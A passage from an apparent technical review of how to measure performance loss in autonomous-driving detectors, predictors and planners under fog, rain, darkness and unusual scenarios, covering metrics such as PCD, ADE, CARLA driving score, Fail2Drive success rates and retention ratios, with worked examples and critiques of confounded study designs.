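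Higher variance shortens the PCD when p is above 50% and lengthens it when p is below 50%. At exactly 50% it has no effect, because a normally distributed score exceeds its mean half the time. For example, where the mean score has fallen to 0.4, the steadier detector exceeds 0.5 in 16% of images and the erratic one in 37%, so only the erratic one passes if p is 30%. Jiang and colleagues suggest low thresholds for emergency braking, where early detection matters more than precision. That is defensible, but an evaluator who wants to penalise unsteady detection needs a p above 50%. The formula also takes the farthest distance that passes, even if a nearer one fails.

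The average PCD, or aPCD, is the PCD averaged over a range of values for both thresholds, and is still in metres. To test it, Jiang and colleagues recorded 1,231 images on the Virginia Smart Road, a test track with artificial rain. The images show a red car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 metres, in clear daylight, rainy daylight, rainy night and rainy night under streetlights. *Perception Characteristics Distance* gives the rainfall as 64 mm per hour, but its supplement gives 20 and 40. They recorded no images on a dry night, so the data can't separate the effect of darkness from that of rain.

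They ran five detectors and five segmentation networks, which outline objects pixel by pixel, without further training. In 11 of 16 experiments, the networks with a high aPCD also did well on the usual scores. The others show what the usual scores can miss. The supplement's results for detecting the car give these losses from clear daylight to rainy night:

| Detector | aPCD, clear day | aPCD, rainy night | Relative drop | AP, clear day | AP, rainy night | Relative drop |
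|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP | 60.2 m | 37.3 m | 38% | 0.421 | 0.133 | 68% |
| DyHead | 71.0 m | 21.5 m | 70% | 0.533 | 0.144 | 73% |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 m | 29.6 m | 68% | 0.553 | 0.125 | 77% |
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 m | 3.8 m | 96% | 0.511 | 0.056 | 89% |

GLIP and DyHead degrade almost equally when measured by AP, but when measured by aPCD, DyHead loses 70% of its range and GLIP only 38%. On the rainy night, GLIP's scores were higher and steadier than DyHead's, and it missed the car completely over a shorter stretch beyond 200 metres.

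For the dummy pedestrian, the choice of measure can determine whether there appears to be a loss at all. From clear daylight to rainy daylight, Grounding DINO's AP improves from 0.071 to 0.103, while its aPCD worsens from 22.4 to 12.6 metres.

A distance can also be compared directly with the car's stopping distance. A car at 50 km/h that reacts after one second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 28 metres. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs about 38 metres. A PCD of 30 metres would therefore be just enough on the dry road but too short on the wet one.

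The tests cover only one car and one dummy, and the dummy wore a plastic poncho that made it easier to see. They also give little information about false alarms. Each network returned only its most confident box for the target, so detecting additional pedestrians that weren't there did not lower its score, although on the road such errors could cause sudden braking.

### Prediction error and critical scenarios

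Average displacement error (ADE), the standard score for a path predictor, is easy to calculate from recordings and has easily understood units. However, it depends heavily on speed and on how far ahead the network predicts. Suppose a predictor always overestimates speed by 10%. Over three seconds, its ADE is about 1.25 metres for a car at 30 km/h and 4.2 metres for one at 100 km/h. The predictor would appear to perform much worse on motorways, though its relative error is the same. Doubling the horizon to six seconds doubles both ADEs, and the ADE caused by an error in acceleration would grow fourfold.

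ADE also doesn't depend on the direction of the error. A prediction one metre short of the recorded position scores the same as one a metre to the side, even if the sideways error puts a cyclist's predicted position in the wrong lane.

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, propose that the score should change with the scenario. On a quiet motorway, a predictor mainly needs to be accurate. At a busy junction, they argue, it should also cover the different things that other drivers might do, so that the car can be cautious. Their method, ED-Eva, has three parts. A small network examines the positions and movements of the car and its neighbours over 15 time steps and estimates the probability c that the scenario is critical. A second calculation measures how widely the predicted paths spread. The third part is ADE with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. The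 final score is

score = c × spread − (1 − c) × ADE.

A test of ED-Eva on 9,059 driving scenarios connected three learned predictors to the same path planner and measured driving performance from collisions, jerkiness and travel time. ADE with its sign reversed had correlations of −0.34 to −0.40 with driving performance, so lower error went with worse driving. Speed may explain this, since fast traffic on an open road produces large errors but may be easy to drive in. ED-Eva's correlations were positive for all three predictors, between 0.18 and 0.27. This is better than ADE, but even the highest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in driving performance. Spread alone had correlations of about −0.59 for two predictors and +0.61 for the third.

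The method also makes the result depend on the estimate of criticality. For example, one predictor might have a spread of 0.056 and an ADE of 1 metre, and another a spread of 0.346 and an ADE of 3 metres. If c is 0.91, their scores are −0.04 and +0.04, so the second predictor scores higher even though its error is three times as large. If c is 0.12, the scores are −0.87 and −2.60, and the first predictor scores much higher. The first predictor's score rises by 0.83 when only c changes, from 0.12 to 0.91, so a comparison between a quiet scenario and a critical one could show an improvement with no change in the predictions.

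Da and colleagues trained the criticality network on simulated driving and report 89% precision, so about 11% of the scenarios it marks as critical are not. Precision does not measure how many critical scenarios the network misses. For a degradation measure, it is safer to fix the weights for each scenario in advance and report error and spread separately.

### Scores for the whole drive

In a closed-loop test, the car's own actions determine what it sees next. The standard score in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, combines progress with penalties. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give it as

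driving score = mean over routes of (route completion × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m),

where route completion is the percentage of the route driven and each infraction contributes a factor p. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, hitting a vehicle by 0.60 and running a red light by 0.70. A car that finishes its route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light therefore scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

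The score combines safety and progress in one number, which is convenient for ranking systems. However, a car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, the same as one that stops safely halfway and receives no other penalty. A car can also score higher by pushing past an obstacle than by waiting behind it. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) reports route completion and the infraction penalty separately, which shows whether a low score in a scenario comes from the car stopping or driving dangerously.

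A network's score also depends on the rules of the test. Wang and colleagues give the example of Hydra-NeXt, a driving network that scores 65.89 when slow driving counts as an infraction and 73.86 under a protocol that scores speed separately and allows more time. An engineer who compared a fog score from one protocol with a clear-weather score from the other could mistake this roughly 8-point difference for an effect of the weather.

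Success rate is stricter than the driving score. It counts only routes that the car completes without an infraction, while the driving score gives partial credit for failed routes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports both on Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 100 standard routes and 100 rare, difficult ones. SimLingo's driving score falls from 82.6 to 71.7 on the difficult routes, a relative drop of 13%, while its success rate falls from 79.3% to 55.0%, a relative drop of 31%. For another network, BevAD, the relative drops are 6% and 18%. Because success rate doesn't distinguish a minor scrape from a fatal collision, it seems sensible to report it with a count of each type of infraction.

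Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that the comfort score in Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, its correlation with stationary time was 0.97. A network that stopped and stayed still in fog could therefore score higher on comfort there than in clear weather. Their corrected score, which uses distance, reduced the correlation to 0.06.

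Mean time between failures, one of the measures that Cheng and colleagues suggested analysing by scenario, is operating time divided by the number of failures. A system that fails twice in 20 hours of night fog has a mean time of 10 hours. This is easy to relate to everyday use, provided that "failure" means the same thing in every scenario. But time is a poor unit for comparing a junction, which takes seconds to cross, with a motorway. Failures per crossing would be fairer. The measure also requires many hours of driving in each scenario, and those hours are hard to collect when the scenario is rare.

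### Whether component loss predicts driving loss

If a drop in a detection or steering score predicted how much worse a car would drive, engineers could do most of their testing on recordings. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested whether it does, using a real car. They applied 41 disturbances to camera images and 31 to data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They started with recordings, then applied suitable disturbances to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat on a public street with a 30 km/h limit. They tested two driving systems, one that steered with a neural network using only camera images and another that grouped LiDAR points into obstacles geometrically and planned a path around them.

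Some camera disturbances that caused little average error on recordings led to unstable steering and failures on the street. For LiDAR, the loss in detection was more consistent but only weakly predicted failures of the whole system. Some disturbances that greatly reduced the component scores had little visible effect on the drive. The test street had no junctions or pedestrian crossings, so these results may not apply to more complicated traffic. They are still strong evidence against relying on component scores alone.

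One reason for the mismatch is that an average steering error can't distinguish a tiny error in every frame from a short burst of large ones on a bend, and the burst is more likely to take the car out of its lane. Another reason is that the next image in a recorded test always comes from the human driver's path, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, whereas a car that drives itself has to cope with the positions its own mistakes have led to.

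Success also depends on the planner. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true positions of all objects within the cameras' view. One succeeded in 89.7% of events and the other in only 56.8%, so even perfect detection could not make the second planner reliable. When the study then improved three detectors, the first planner succeeded more often with all three, but the second with only two.

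Other studies have measured path error and collisions under the same sensor disturbance. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) removed every camera view except the front one from an end-to-end network. Average path error rose from 0.59 to 0.68 metres (a 15% increase), while the collision rate rose from 0.09% to 0.22% (a 144% increase). With blank images, path error rose to about 5 times its original value and the collision rate to about 20 times.

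A repair can also affect path error and collisions differently. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) adjusted six driving models while they were running. In dense fog, this recovered 57.6% of the loss in path error but only 23.3% of the loss in collision performance. Under brightness changes, it recovered less of the loss in path error (24.7%) than in collision performance (32.2%). No single conversion factor from path error to collisions would fit both conditions.

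Some scores computed from recorded data correlate better with CARLA driving score than path error does. Wang and colleagues compared published results for different driving networks and found no significant correlation between path error and driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the seven pairs in their table give −0.14. The PDM score, which combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with driving score across eight networks.

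This is encouraging, but the sample is only eight networks, and the comparison is between different networks rather than between one network's scores in clear weather and in fog. The strongest single component was progress, at 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. That may reflect the driving score's reward for progress as much as it reflects safety. Wang and colleagues also cite work at Waymo in which recorded-data loss and closed-loop failures followed a regular relationship within one family of networks but not across different designs. A team could therefore reasonably look for such a relationship in its own system, as long as it rechecks the relationship in each scenario.

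### A rule for choosing

The score should track harm in the scenario, and a given value should mean the same thing in every scenario being compared. An engineer can check both requirements before running any large test.

A score that reflects harm should rank two failures correctly when one is clearly more serious. AP fails this check in the low-sun example because it gives the same value whether the missed pedestrian is 8 metres away or 60. A score that is comparable across scenarios should stay the same when the scenario changes but the network's quality doesn't. ADE fails this check because the same 10% error in speed gives different values on a town street and a motorway.

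Sometimes a simple adjustment is enough. Dividing ADE by the distance travelled gives about 5% at both speeds, but this doesn't work for a stationary road user. Subtracting stopping distance from PCD gives a margin of +2 metres on the dry road in the earlier example and −8 metres on the wet one, so the loss from rain shows up even if the detection range is the same on both.

Scenarios with different dangers may need different definitions of failure, such as hitting a pedestrian at a crossing or drifting out of the lane on a bend. The engineer can still compare the share of encounters that end in failure across scenarios, while also reporting how serious each type of failure is. Component scores then help show why that share has risen.

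## Building a comparison in which only the condition changes

After choosing a score, the engineer needs two sets of test data, one from the baseline condition and one from the scenario. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of fog only if the sets are otherwise alike. Any other difference between them is a confounder. If the foggy clips come from quiet country roads and the clear ones from a city centre, the lighter traffic can offset some or all of fog's effect on the score.

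What counts as a confounder depends on the question. In rain, fewer people are out walking, and those who are often carry umbrellas. A developer who wants to know what rain does to the camera image should keep the pedestrians the same in both sets. They should be allowed to differ if an operator wants to know how well the car will drive on rainy days, because the car will encounter those changes along with the rain. The studies below are mostly designed to answer the developer's question.

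### What each source of test data holds constant

| Source | What stays the same | What remains a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings in real conditions | Very little, unless the team plans for it | Place, traffic, season, camera and labelling can all differ |
| Artificially disturbed recordings | Every object, the viewpoint and the labels | The fog or rain is an imitation |
| Simulation | The road, the starting positions and the traffic settings | The whole scene is an imitation, and runs vary by chance |

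Only real recordings capture every effect of rain, including reflections on the road and drops on the lens. But nobody can make the same traffic pass once in dry weather and again in rain. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026), a study of how image noise affects object detectors, calls well-annotated real pairs of clean and degraded images "nearly impossible to find".

Artificial disturbance avoids this problem. When software adds fog to a clear image, every car stays where it was and the original labels still apply. This works only if the disturbance leaves the correct answer unchanged. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, found 38 types of disturbance in the literature and kept 32. They dropped rotations, for example, because no steering command makes sense for an upside-down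 road. They also dropped images altered by generative models, which can distort the scene. Pasandideh and Rettberg used a generative model to add fog in their lane-following test, so an evaluator would want to check that the lane markings stayed in place.

Simulation can hold the traffic constant at least at the start of a closed-loop test. If the car brakes earlier in fog, the drivers behind it react, and the run diverges from the one without fog. The fog caused that divergence, so its effect should count toward the measured performance loss. Chance variation should be excluded, but it is hard to remove. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) note in *Beyond Infraction Scores* that two runs in the CARLA simulator can differ even with the same random seed, which is supposed to fix the simulator's random choices. Each condition therefore needs several runs.

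### Whether artificial weather predicts real losses

The most direct evidence comes from segmentation networks. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares how various networks perform on artificially corrupted images and on ACDC, a dataset of real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Networks with a high average score across all the artificial corruptions, at severity level 3, also tended to do well on ACDC. The paper describes this correlation as very strong, and it was even stronger with a worst-case score instead of the average. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which presents the same analysis, adds that performance under artificial snow alone also correlates strongly with performance on ACDC. Both papers conclude that researchers do not need to collect images of real bad weather.

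That conclusion goes too far if the goal is to measure the size of a loss. A high correlation shows that networks that score higher on one test tend to score higher on the other. Suppose three networks all score 70 in clear weather, then 60, 50 and 40 in artificial fog and 45, 30 and 15 in real fog. The correlation between the fog scores is perfect, but the losses are 10, 20 and 30 points in artificial fog and 25, 40 and 55 in real fog. A generally better network also tends to score higher on both tests, so the scores can correlate even if the artificial weather doesn't resemble real weather.

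The severity levels are another weakness, because Lambertenghi and colleagues set them by eye. They strengthened each disturbance until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum and divided the range into five equal steps. This keeps the test images usable, but it doesn't connect level 3 fog to any visibility in metres. They also acknowledge that many common disturbances don't represent weather. Retraining with those disturbances still helped their networks adapt to changes in the weather, so the disturbances and weather probably have something in common.

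An artificial disturbance may not need to look like the weather it represents. Pathak and colleagues examined the internal features a detector computes from real driving images. Rain and snow shifted these features little, whereas cloudy and overcast images formed separate clusters. The researchers used motion blur to imitate the small shift and air turbulence to imitate the large one.

Artificial images are therefore reasonable for comparing candidate networks and deciding which conditions are worth testing for real, but they are much less reliable for predicting how much a particular network's performance will drop in real fog.

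### Five detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, used only real images. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving videos. Three were versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors that process the image in a single pass. The fourth, Faster R-CNN, proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. The fifth, DETR, uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They used another 3,563 clear images from BDD100K as the baseline and took the images for the four difficult conditions from ACDC.

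The score is mAP over cars, buses, trucks and pedestrians, with an IoU threshold of 0.5. The relative drops below are the published figures, and the fog scores are averages of the published results for the four classes.

| Detector | Clear score | Fog score | Fog drop | Rain drop | Snow drop | Night drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.608 | 0.00% | 29.38% | 23.53% | 57.51% |
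| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.15% | 24.57% | 23.32% | 52.76% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.00% | 24.11% | 24.36% | 53.58% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.600 | 0.00% | 19.15% | 16.05% | 50.39% |
| DETR | 0.279 | 0.271 | 2.97% | 35.39% | 24.40% | 62.90% |

Night was the worst condition for every detector, and DETR had the largest drop, at 62.90%. DETR was also by far the weakest detector in clear weather. Mahin and colleagues trained all five detectors with the same learning rate and number of rounds, which may suit some designs better than others. DETR's large drop could therefore come partly from poor training.

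The night figures also depend heavily on a small number of buses and trucks. mAP gives each class equal weight, so half of the night score comes from 57 buses and 22 trucks, and the other half from 2,000 cars and 829 pedestrians. For cars and pedestrians alone, the drop at night ranges from 27% to 39%, instead of 50% to 63%. Night is still the worst condition, but by a smaller margin.

### Why fog seemed harmless

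Three of the five detectors scored higher in fog than in clear weather, including Faster R-CNN, which improved by 7%. The published drops don't show this because the formula sets any improvement to zero.

Something other than the fog must have raised the scores, because fog doesn't make cars and people easier to see. One cause is that all five detectors found buses more accurately in fog, where the images contain only 23 buses. Without buses, four detectors lose between 2% and 11% in fog, and only Faster R-CNN still improves. Pedestrian AP also falls by 9% to 13% in fog for every detector, a drop that isn't visible in the overall score.

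Four of the five detectors scored slightly higher on cars in the snow images than on cars in clear weather. The snow images contain 2,371 cars, so a small sample can't explain this result. It suggests that the ACDC images are easier in some respect unrelated to weather.

The object counts are a likely reason. The clear BDD100K test images contain an average of 13.2 labelled objects, compared with 5.7 in the fog images, 5.9 in rain, 6.8 in snow and 6.0 at night. In tests on everyday photographs, Pathak and colleagues found that detectors handled noise well when an image contained one or two objects and less well when it contained more than three, with the decline levelling off at around ten. Noise also impaired the detection of large objects less than that of small ones. If the ACDC scenes are emptier and their objects closer, a detector could do as well there in fog as on a crowded American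 street in sunshine.

The labels may also inflate the detector's score in fog. In *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), annotators first marked what they could identify in the foggy image, then filled in the gaps using a clear photograph of the same place and the original video. The clear photograph can reveal a kerb or building behind the fog, but not a pedestrian who was there only on the foggy day. The video may help, but annotators left anything still unclear unlabelled. The test labels therefore probably omit some people whom the fog hid completely, and a detector isn't penalised for missing them. The fog images average 0.5 labelled pedestrians each, compared with 1.2 in the clear BDD100K images and 1.6 in the ACDC snow images.

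Other differences work in the opposite direction. The detectors were trained on BDD100K, so its clear test images resemble their training data in streets, cameras and labeling. ACDC was recorded in Switzerland with a different camera, and its annotators may distinguish vans from trucks differently. These differences would probably lower the scores even on a clear day.

Mahin and colleagues say that their design isolates degradation "caused solely by environmental domain shift", meaning the change in weather and light. It doesn't, because the measured drop has two parts:

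measured drop = (BDD100K clear − ACDC clear) + (ACDC clear − ACDC fog)

The first bracket is the effect of changing datasets, and the second is the effect of fog. Suppose YOLO11m would score 0.750 on clear ACDC images. Changing datasets would then have raised its score by 0.068, and fog would have lowered it by 0.062, a relative drop of 8%. If it would instead score 0.650 on those images, fog would have raised its score. The study contains no scores on clear ACDC images, so we can't tell from it whether fog raised or lowered the score.

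The rain results have another problem. Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images, but Sakaridis and colleagues describe only 1,000, and the origin of the other 661 is unclear.

The large drop at night is probably real, since it is much bigger than the drops in the other three conditions and all four involve the same dataset change. But its exact size is uncertain for the reasons above. Comparing day and night images within BDD100K would be a better test, because the country and the labelling rules would stay the same. This is possible because about 40% of the dataset's object-detection images show night scenes, as Sakaridis and colleagues note.

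### Matching places, clips and objects

To allow closer comparisons, ACDC pairs every foggy, rainy, snowy or night image with one taken in clear daylight from roughly the same viewpoint. Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route in one difficult condition, then drove it again in clear daylight. They matched the images by aligning the two sequences of GPS positions as a whole, which handles routes that loop back on themselves better than picking the nearest point for each frame.

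The pairs hold the road, the buildings and the signs constant, but not the traffic. A network that labels road surface can be compared almost directly, while a pedestrian detector is tested on different people against the same background. The camera was also in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so a comparison of fog with clear weather includes the effect of the glass, but a comparison of night with clear weather doesn't.

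The 2021 paper describes labels for the 4,006 images in difficult conditions but not for the matching clear images. To get the missing clear ACDC score, an evaluator would have to label at least a sample of the clear images. Drawing boxes around four kinds of object takes much less work than ACDC's pixel-by-pixel labeling, which took 3.3 hours per image. Labeling the clear images this way would be a modest job compared with recording a new dataset.

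A team with access to a test track can also keep the objects the same. Jiang and colleagues photographed the same car and dummy pedestrian in clear and rainy conditions, but they tested only one car and one dummy.

Adding disturbances artificially to recorded video keeps everything else in the scene the same. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) starts with ten clips of about 4.3 seconds each from Michigan roads, seven recorded by day and three at night. It applies 12 disturbances, including fog, glare, motion blur and drops on the lens, at five severity levels, producing 600 clips. Each disturbed frame lines up pixel by pixel with its clean original, and the metadata records the settings used to produce it. Any difference in a network's output must therefore come from the disturbance.

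DRIVE-C has no boxes around objects, so an evaluator can't calculate mAP without adding them. But because the disturbed frames line up with the clean ones, labels for the 1,280 clean frames would also work for all 76,800 disturbed frames. It takes less work to compare the network's output on each disturbed clip with its output on the clean version. This measures how much the output changes, but a change isn't always a decline, because the original output may have been wrong. The 600 clips also show only ten places on two days in April 2026, so a precise loss on DRIVE-C may not apply to other roads.

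If a team has only unmatched recordings, it can compare like with like by grouping objects by size or distance. Suppose a detector finds these shares of pedestrians:

| | Share of pedestrians who are near | Near pedestrians found | Far pedestrians found | All pedestrians found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Fog | 80% | 85% | 35% | 75% |

The detector does worse in fog at both distances, yet its overall recall rises from 70% to 75% because more of the pedestrians in the fog images are near. To correct for this, the evaluator weights the fog results by the mix of near and far pedestrians in the clear images, which gives 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 35 = 60%, a loss of 10 points instead of a gain of 5. Something similar may have happened in the study by Mahin and colleagues, although they don't break down their results by object size.

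Box height in pixels can stand in for distance if both sets come from the same kind of camera. If the lenses or resolutions differ, the same pedestrian at the same distance has a different pixel height, so the evaluator needs distances from LiDAR or a map. Grouping by distance also can't restore people the annotators never saw. It works for recall because overall recall is the average of the groups' recalls, weighted by the number of objects in each. mAP can't be split this way, so an evaluator who prefers AP should calculate and report it separately for near and far objects.

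### Fail2Drive

In simulation, a team can build matched pairs for the whole drive. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), the benchmark on which SimLingo's success rate fell so sharply, has 200 standard and difficult CARLA routes, which form 100 pairs and average 219 metres in length. Both routes in a pair have the same location, starting positions and traffic settings, and they differ in only one chosen factor. For example, an animal instead of a pedestrian crosses the road, or a parked car stands at an unusual angle.

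The benchmark has 17 new types of scenario in four groups. Some add an object that should make no difference, such as a traffic cone in the next lane. Others require the car to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle or brake for one. The last group requires behaviour that is rare in CARLA's standard scenarios, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned driving models and a rule-based expert, with three runs per route, and measured these success rates:

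| Model | Standard routes | Changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The average relative drop for the seven learned models is 22.8%, or 15 percentage points. Orion has the smallest drop, but it already fails almost half of the standard routes.

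Pairing lets researchers trace a failure to its cause. In one type of scenario, a wall blocks the road, and on four of the five routes it carries a full-size photograph of a road. The four strongest learned models scored close to 100 on the matching routes without the wall and zero with it. They include TransFuser++, whose LiDAR should register a solid wall whatever picture is on it. Because the road and traffic were the same, Gerstenecker and colleagues could attribute the drop to the wall.

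Changing one factor can still change the task. A car that could overtake an obstacle must stop and wait if a full roadblock replaces it, so the drop in performance reflects both the unfamiliar surroundings and the different correct action. The four strongest models lost the most in this group of scenarios, an average of 53.6% on a score that combines driving score and success rate. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer directly to real roads.

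### A hard scenario or a weak network

A drop in performance can mean that the scenario is hard for any system, or that this network handles it worse than it should. If dense fog hides the road from every camera, the car needs another sensor or a lower speed, but if a better-trained network would cope, the team should improve the network. A matched pair can't distinguish these cases, because it shows only how much one network loses. The evaluator needs a second system for comparison.

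In Fail2Drive, the rule-based expert serves this purpose. It reads the positions of all objects directly from the simulator and loses only 1.8%, which shows that nearly all the routes are passable. PlanT 2.0 also receives object positions from the simulator but loses 31.8%. Perception errors can't explain that gap, so the most likely cause is what PlanT 2.0 learned about driving.

The expert's performance drops little partly because the benchmark's developers extended the expert's rules to cover the new scenarios. An expert's success shows that a scenario is passable, but an expert can also fail a passable scenario. In a test by Bulat and colleagues, a vending machine stood partly in the lane, and the expert hit it in every run, although measurements showed that the car could always get past.

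An expert that reads positions from the simulator is also no help in judging how much fog a camera can cope with, because fog doesn't affect it. For that, the better reference is a network of the same design that has trained on the condition. Sakaridis and colleagues did this with DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network. One version trained on clear images from Cityscapes, another dataset of street scenes, and the others trained on a single ACDC condition. The scores are mean IoU over 19 classes, in per cent:

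| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (Cityscapes) | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| Rain (ACDC) | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| Same condition as the test (ACDC) | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

At night, the version of the network trained on clear images scores 25.0 and the version trained on night images scores 59.2. The night images must therefore contain enough information for the higher score, so at least 34 points of the first version's shortfall are avoidable.

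Part of the 34-point gain at night must come from something the ACDC training sets share, such as Swiss streets, the same camera or generally poor images, rather than from training on darkness. The version trained on rain was not trained on any of ACDC's night images, yet it scores 46.0 at night, which accounts for 21 of the 34 points. In fog, it comes within 3.5 points of the version trained on fog. The choice of reference model therefore introduces the same dataset confounder as in the study by Mahin and colleagues.

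Training one network on both datasets gives a rough idea of how much of the loss comes from harder images. HRNet, another segmentation network, scored 80.4 on Cityscapes but 35.3 on ACDC when trained on Cityscapes alone, a loss of 45.1 points. After training on both, it scored 81.2 and 74.8, a loss of 6.4 points. If the jointly trained network is a fair reference, about 39 of the 45 points come from gaps in training and about 6 from harder images. A better network might lose fewer than 6 points, so this is an upper estimate of the loss that harder images make unavoidable for a network of this kind.

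Mahin and colleagues have no such reference, so the 50% to 63% drops they measured at night could reflect missing training data, the limits of the camera or both. They could help separate these explanations, without introducing a new country or camera, by training one of their detectors on both clear and night images from BDD100K and then testing it on held-out night images.

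## Turning scores into a degradation figure

Once an engineer has a baseline score and a score for each scenario, several formulas can turn them into a measure of degradation. The formulas can disagree about which network is better. Take three invented pedestrian detectors, where each score is the percentage of pedestrians that the detector finds:

| Detector | Clear (baseline) | Fog | Rain | Night |
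|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 54 | 48 | 36 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A finds more pedestrians than B in every condition except night. C is close to useless.

### Drops and retention

A's absolute drop from clear weather is 8 points in fog, 20 in rain and 50 at night, while B's is 6, 12 and 24. These figures are easy to interpret, since a drop of 50 points means the detector misses 50 more pedestrians in every hundred. But a detector with a low baseline has fewer points to lose, so the absolute drop favours weak detectors.

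The relative drop partly corrects for this by dividing the drop by the baseline. In fog, A and B both have a relative drop of 10%. The retention ratio is the score in the scenario divided by the baseline, which equals one minus the relative drop. A's ratio is 0.90 in fog, 0.75 in rain and 0.375 at night, and B's is 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60.

C has a perfect retention ratio of 1 everywhere, although it misses four pedestrians in five. Any formula that compares a network only with itself can rate a poor network highly. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports a milder case from simulated darkness. CenterPoint, a LiDAR-only detector, scores 56.3 mAP on clean data and at every level of darkness. BEVFusion-MIT, which combines LiDAR with cameras, falls from 66.9 to 62.1 at the darkest level. It retains only 93% of its score but is still almost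 6 points better than CenterPoint.

Relative drops can also make a serious loss look small when the baseline is high. If a network's accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, the relative drop is about 1%, but the error rate doubles.

Dividing the error in the scenario by the baseline error would show the doubling, but a high baseline error makes this ratio look good too. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio for path predictors. In simulated darkness, UniAD's collision rate rises from 0.13% to 0.35%, a ratio of 269%, while OpenEMMA's falls slightly from 0.58% to 0.55%, a ratio of 96%. By this measure OpenEMMA looks far more robust, even though it collides more often than UniAD in the dark. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that OpenEMMA's high baseline rate explains its low ratio.

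The formula also multiplies the ratio by one plus the share of invalid outputs, because some networks that answer in text fail to return a usable path. This penalty is too weak, since it can at most double the ratio, even for a network that never returns a valid path. With malicious instructions added to its prompt, RoboDriveVLM returned no valid path in 2,916 of 5,689 cases. Its collision rate on the remaining cases was lower than on clean data, so the final figure was 101%, or almost no degradation.

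### Averaging over conditions

A benchmark with many conditions usually averages them. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied 15 types of disturbance at five severity levels each and defined two summary figures:

- mean performance under corruption (mPC) = the mean score over all severity levels and then over all types
- relative performance under corruption (rPC) = mPC ÷ clean score

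If fog, rain and night are the three types, A has the higher mPC, at 54 to B's 46. But B has the higher rPC, because it keeps 46 ÷ 60 = 0.77 of its clean score, while A keeps 54 ÷ 80 = 0.68.

Michaelis and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN retained 60% of its score on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, but only 33% on the street scenes of Cityscapes. They cite the many small objects in Cityscapes as a reason. Different scoring could also account for part of the gap. Under the PASCAL score, a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5, while the Cityscapes score averages over thresholds up to 0.95, so a slightly misplaced box lowers the Cityscapes score more.

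Their results also include a case where absolute and relative drops lead to different conclusions. Giving Faster R-CNN a larger image-processing network raised its clean score on COCO, another set of everyday photographs, from 36.3 to 41.3 and its mPC from 18.2 to 23.4. The absolute drop hardly changed, from 18.1 to 17.9 points, while rPC rose from 50% to 57%. The larger network is therefore more robust by rPC but about equally robust by absolute drop, because it scores about 5 points higher both with and without disturbances.

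Later benchmarks use the same ratio under other names. In *Robo3D* (2023), a benchmark for LiDAR perception, it is the "resilience rate":

resilience rate = mean score over three severity levels ÷ clean score.

*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this ratio the "resilience score". The Weather Robustness Index that Mahin and colleagues used in 2026 is the same ratio, but with four real conditions instead of artificial disturbances and no severity levels. Faster R-CNN had the highest index, 0.80, which they label "moderately robust". YOLO11m got 0.75, or "moderately weak". Yet YOLO11m scored higher than Faster R-CNN in clear weather, fog, rain, snow and at night, so the better index is no reason to choose Faster R-CNN over YOLO11m for accuracy.

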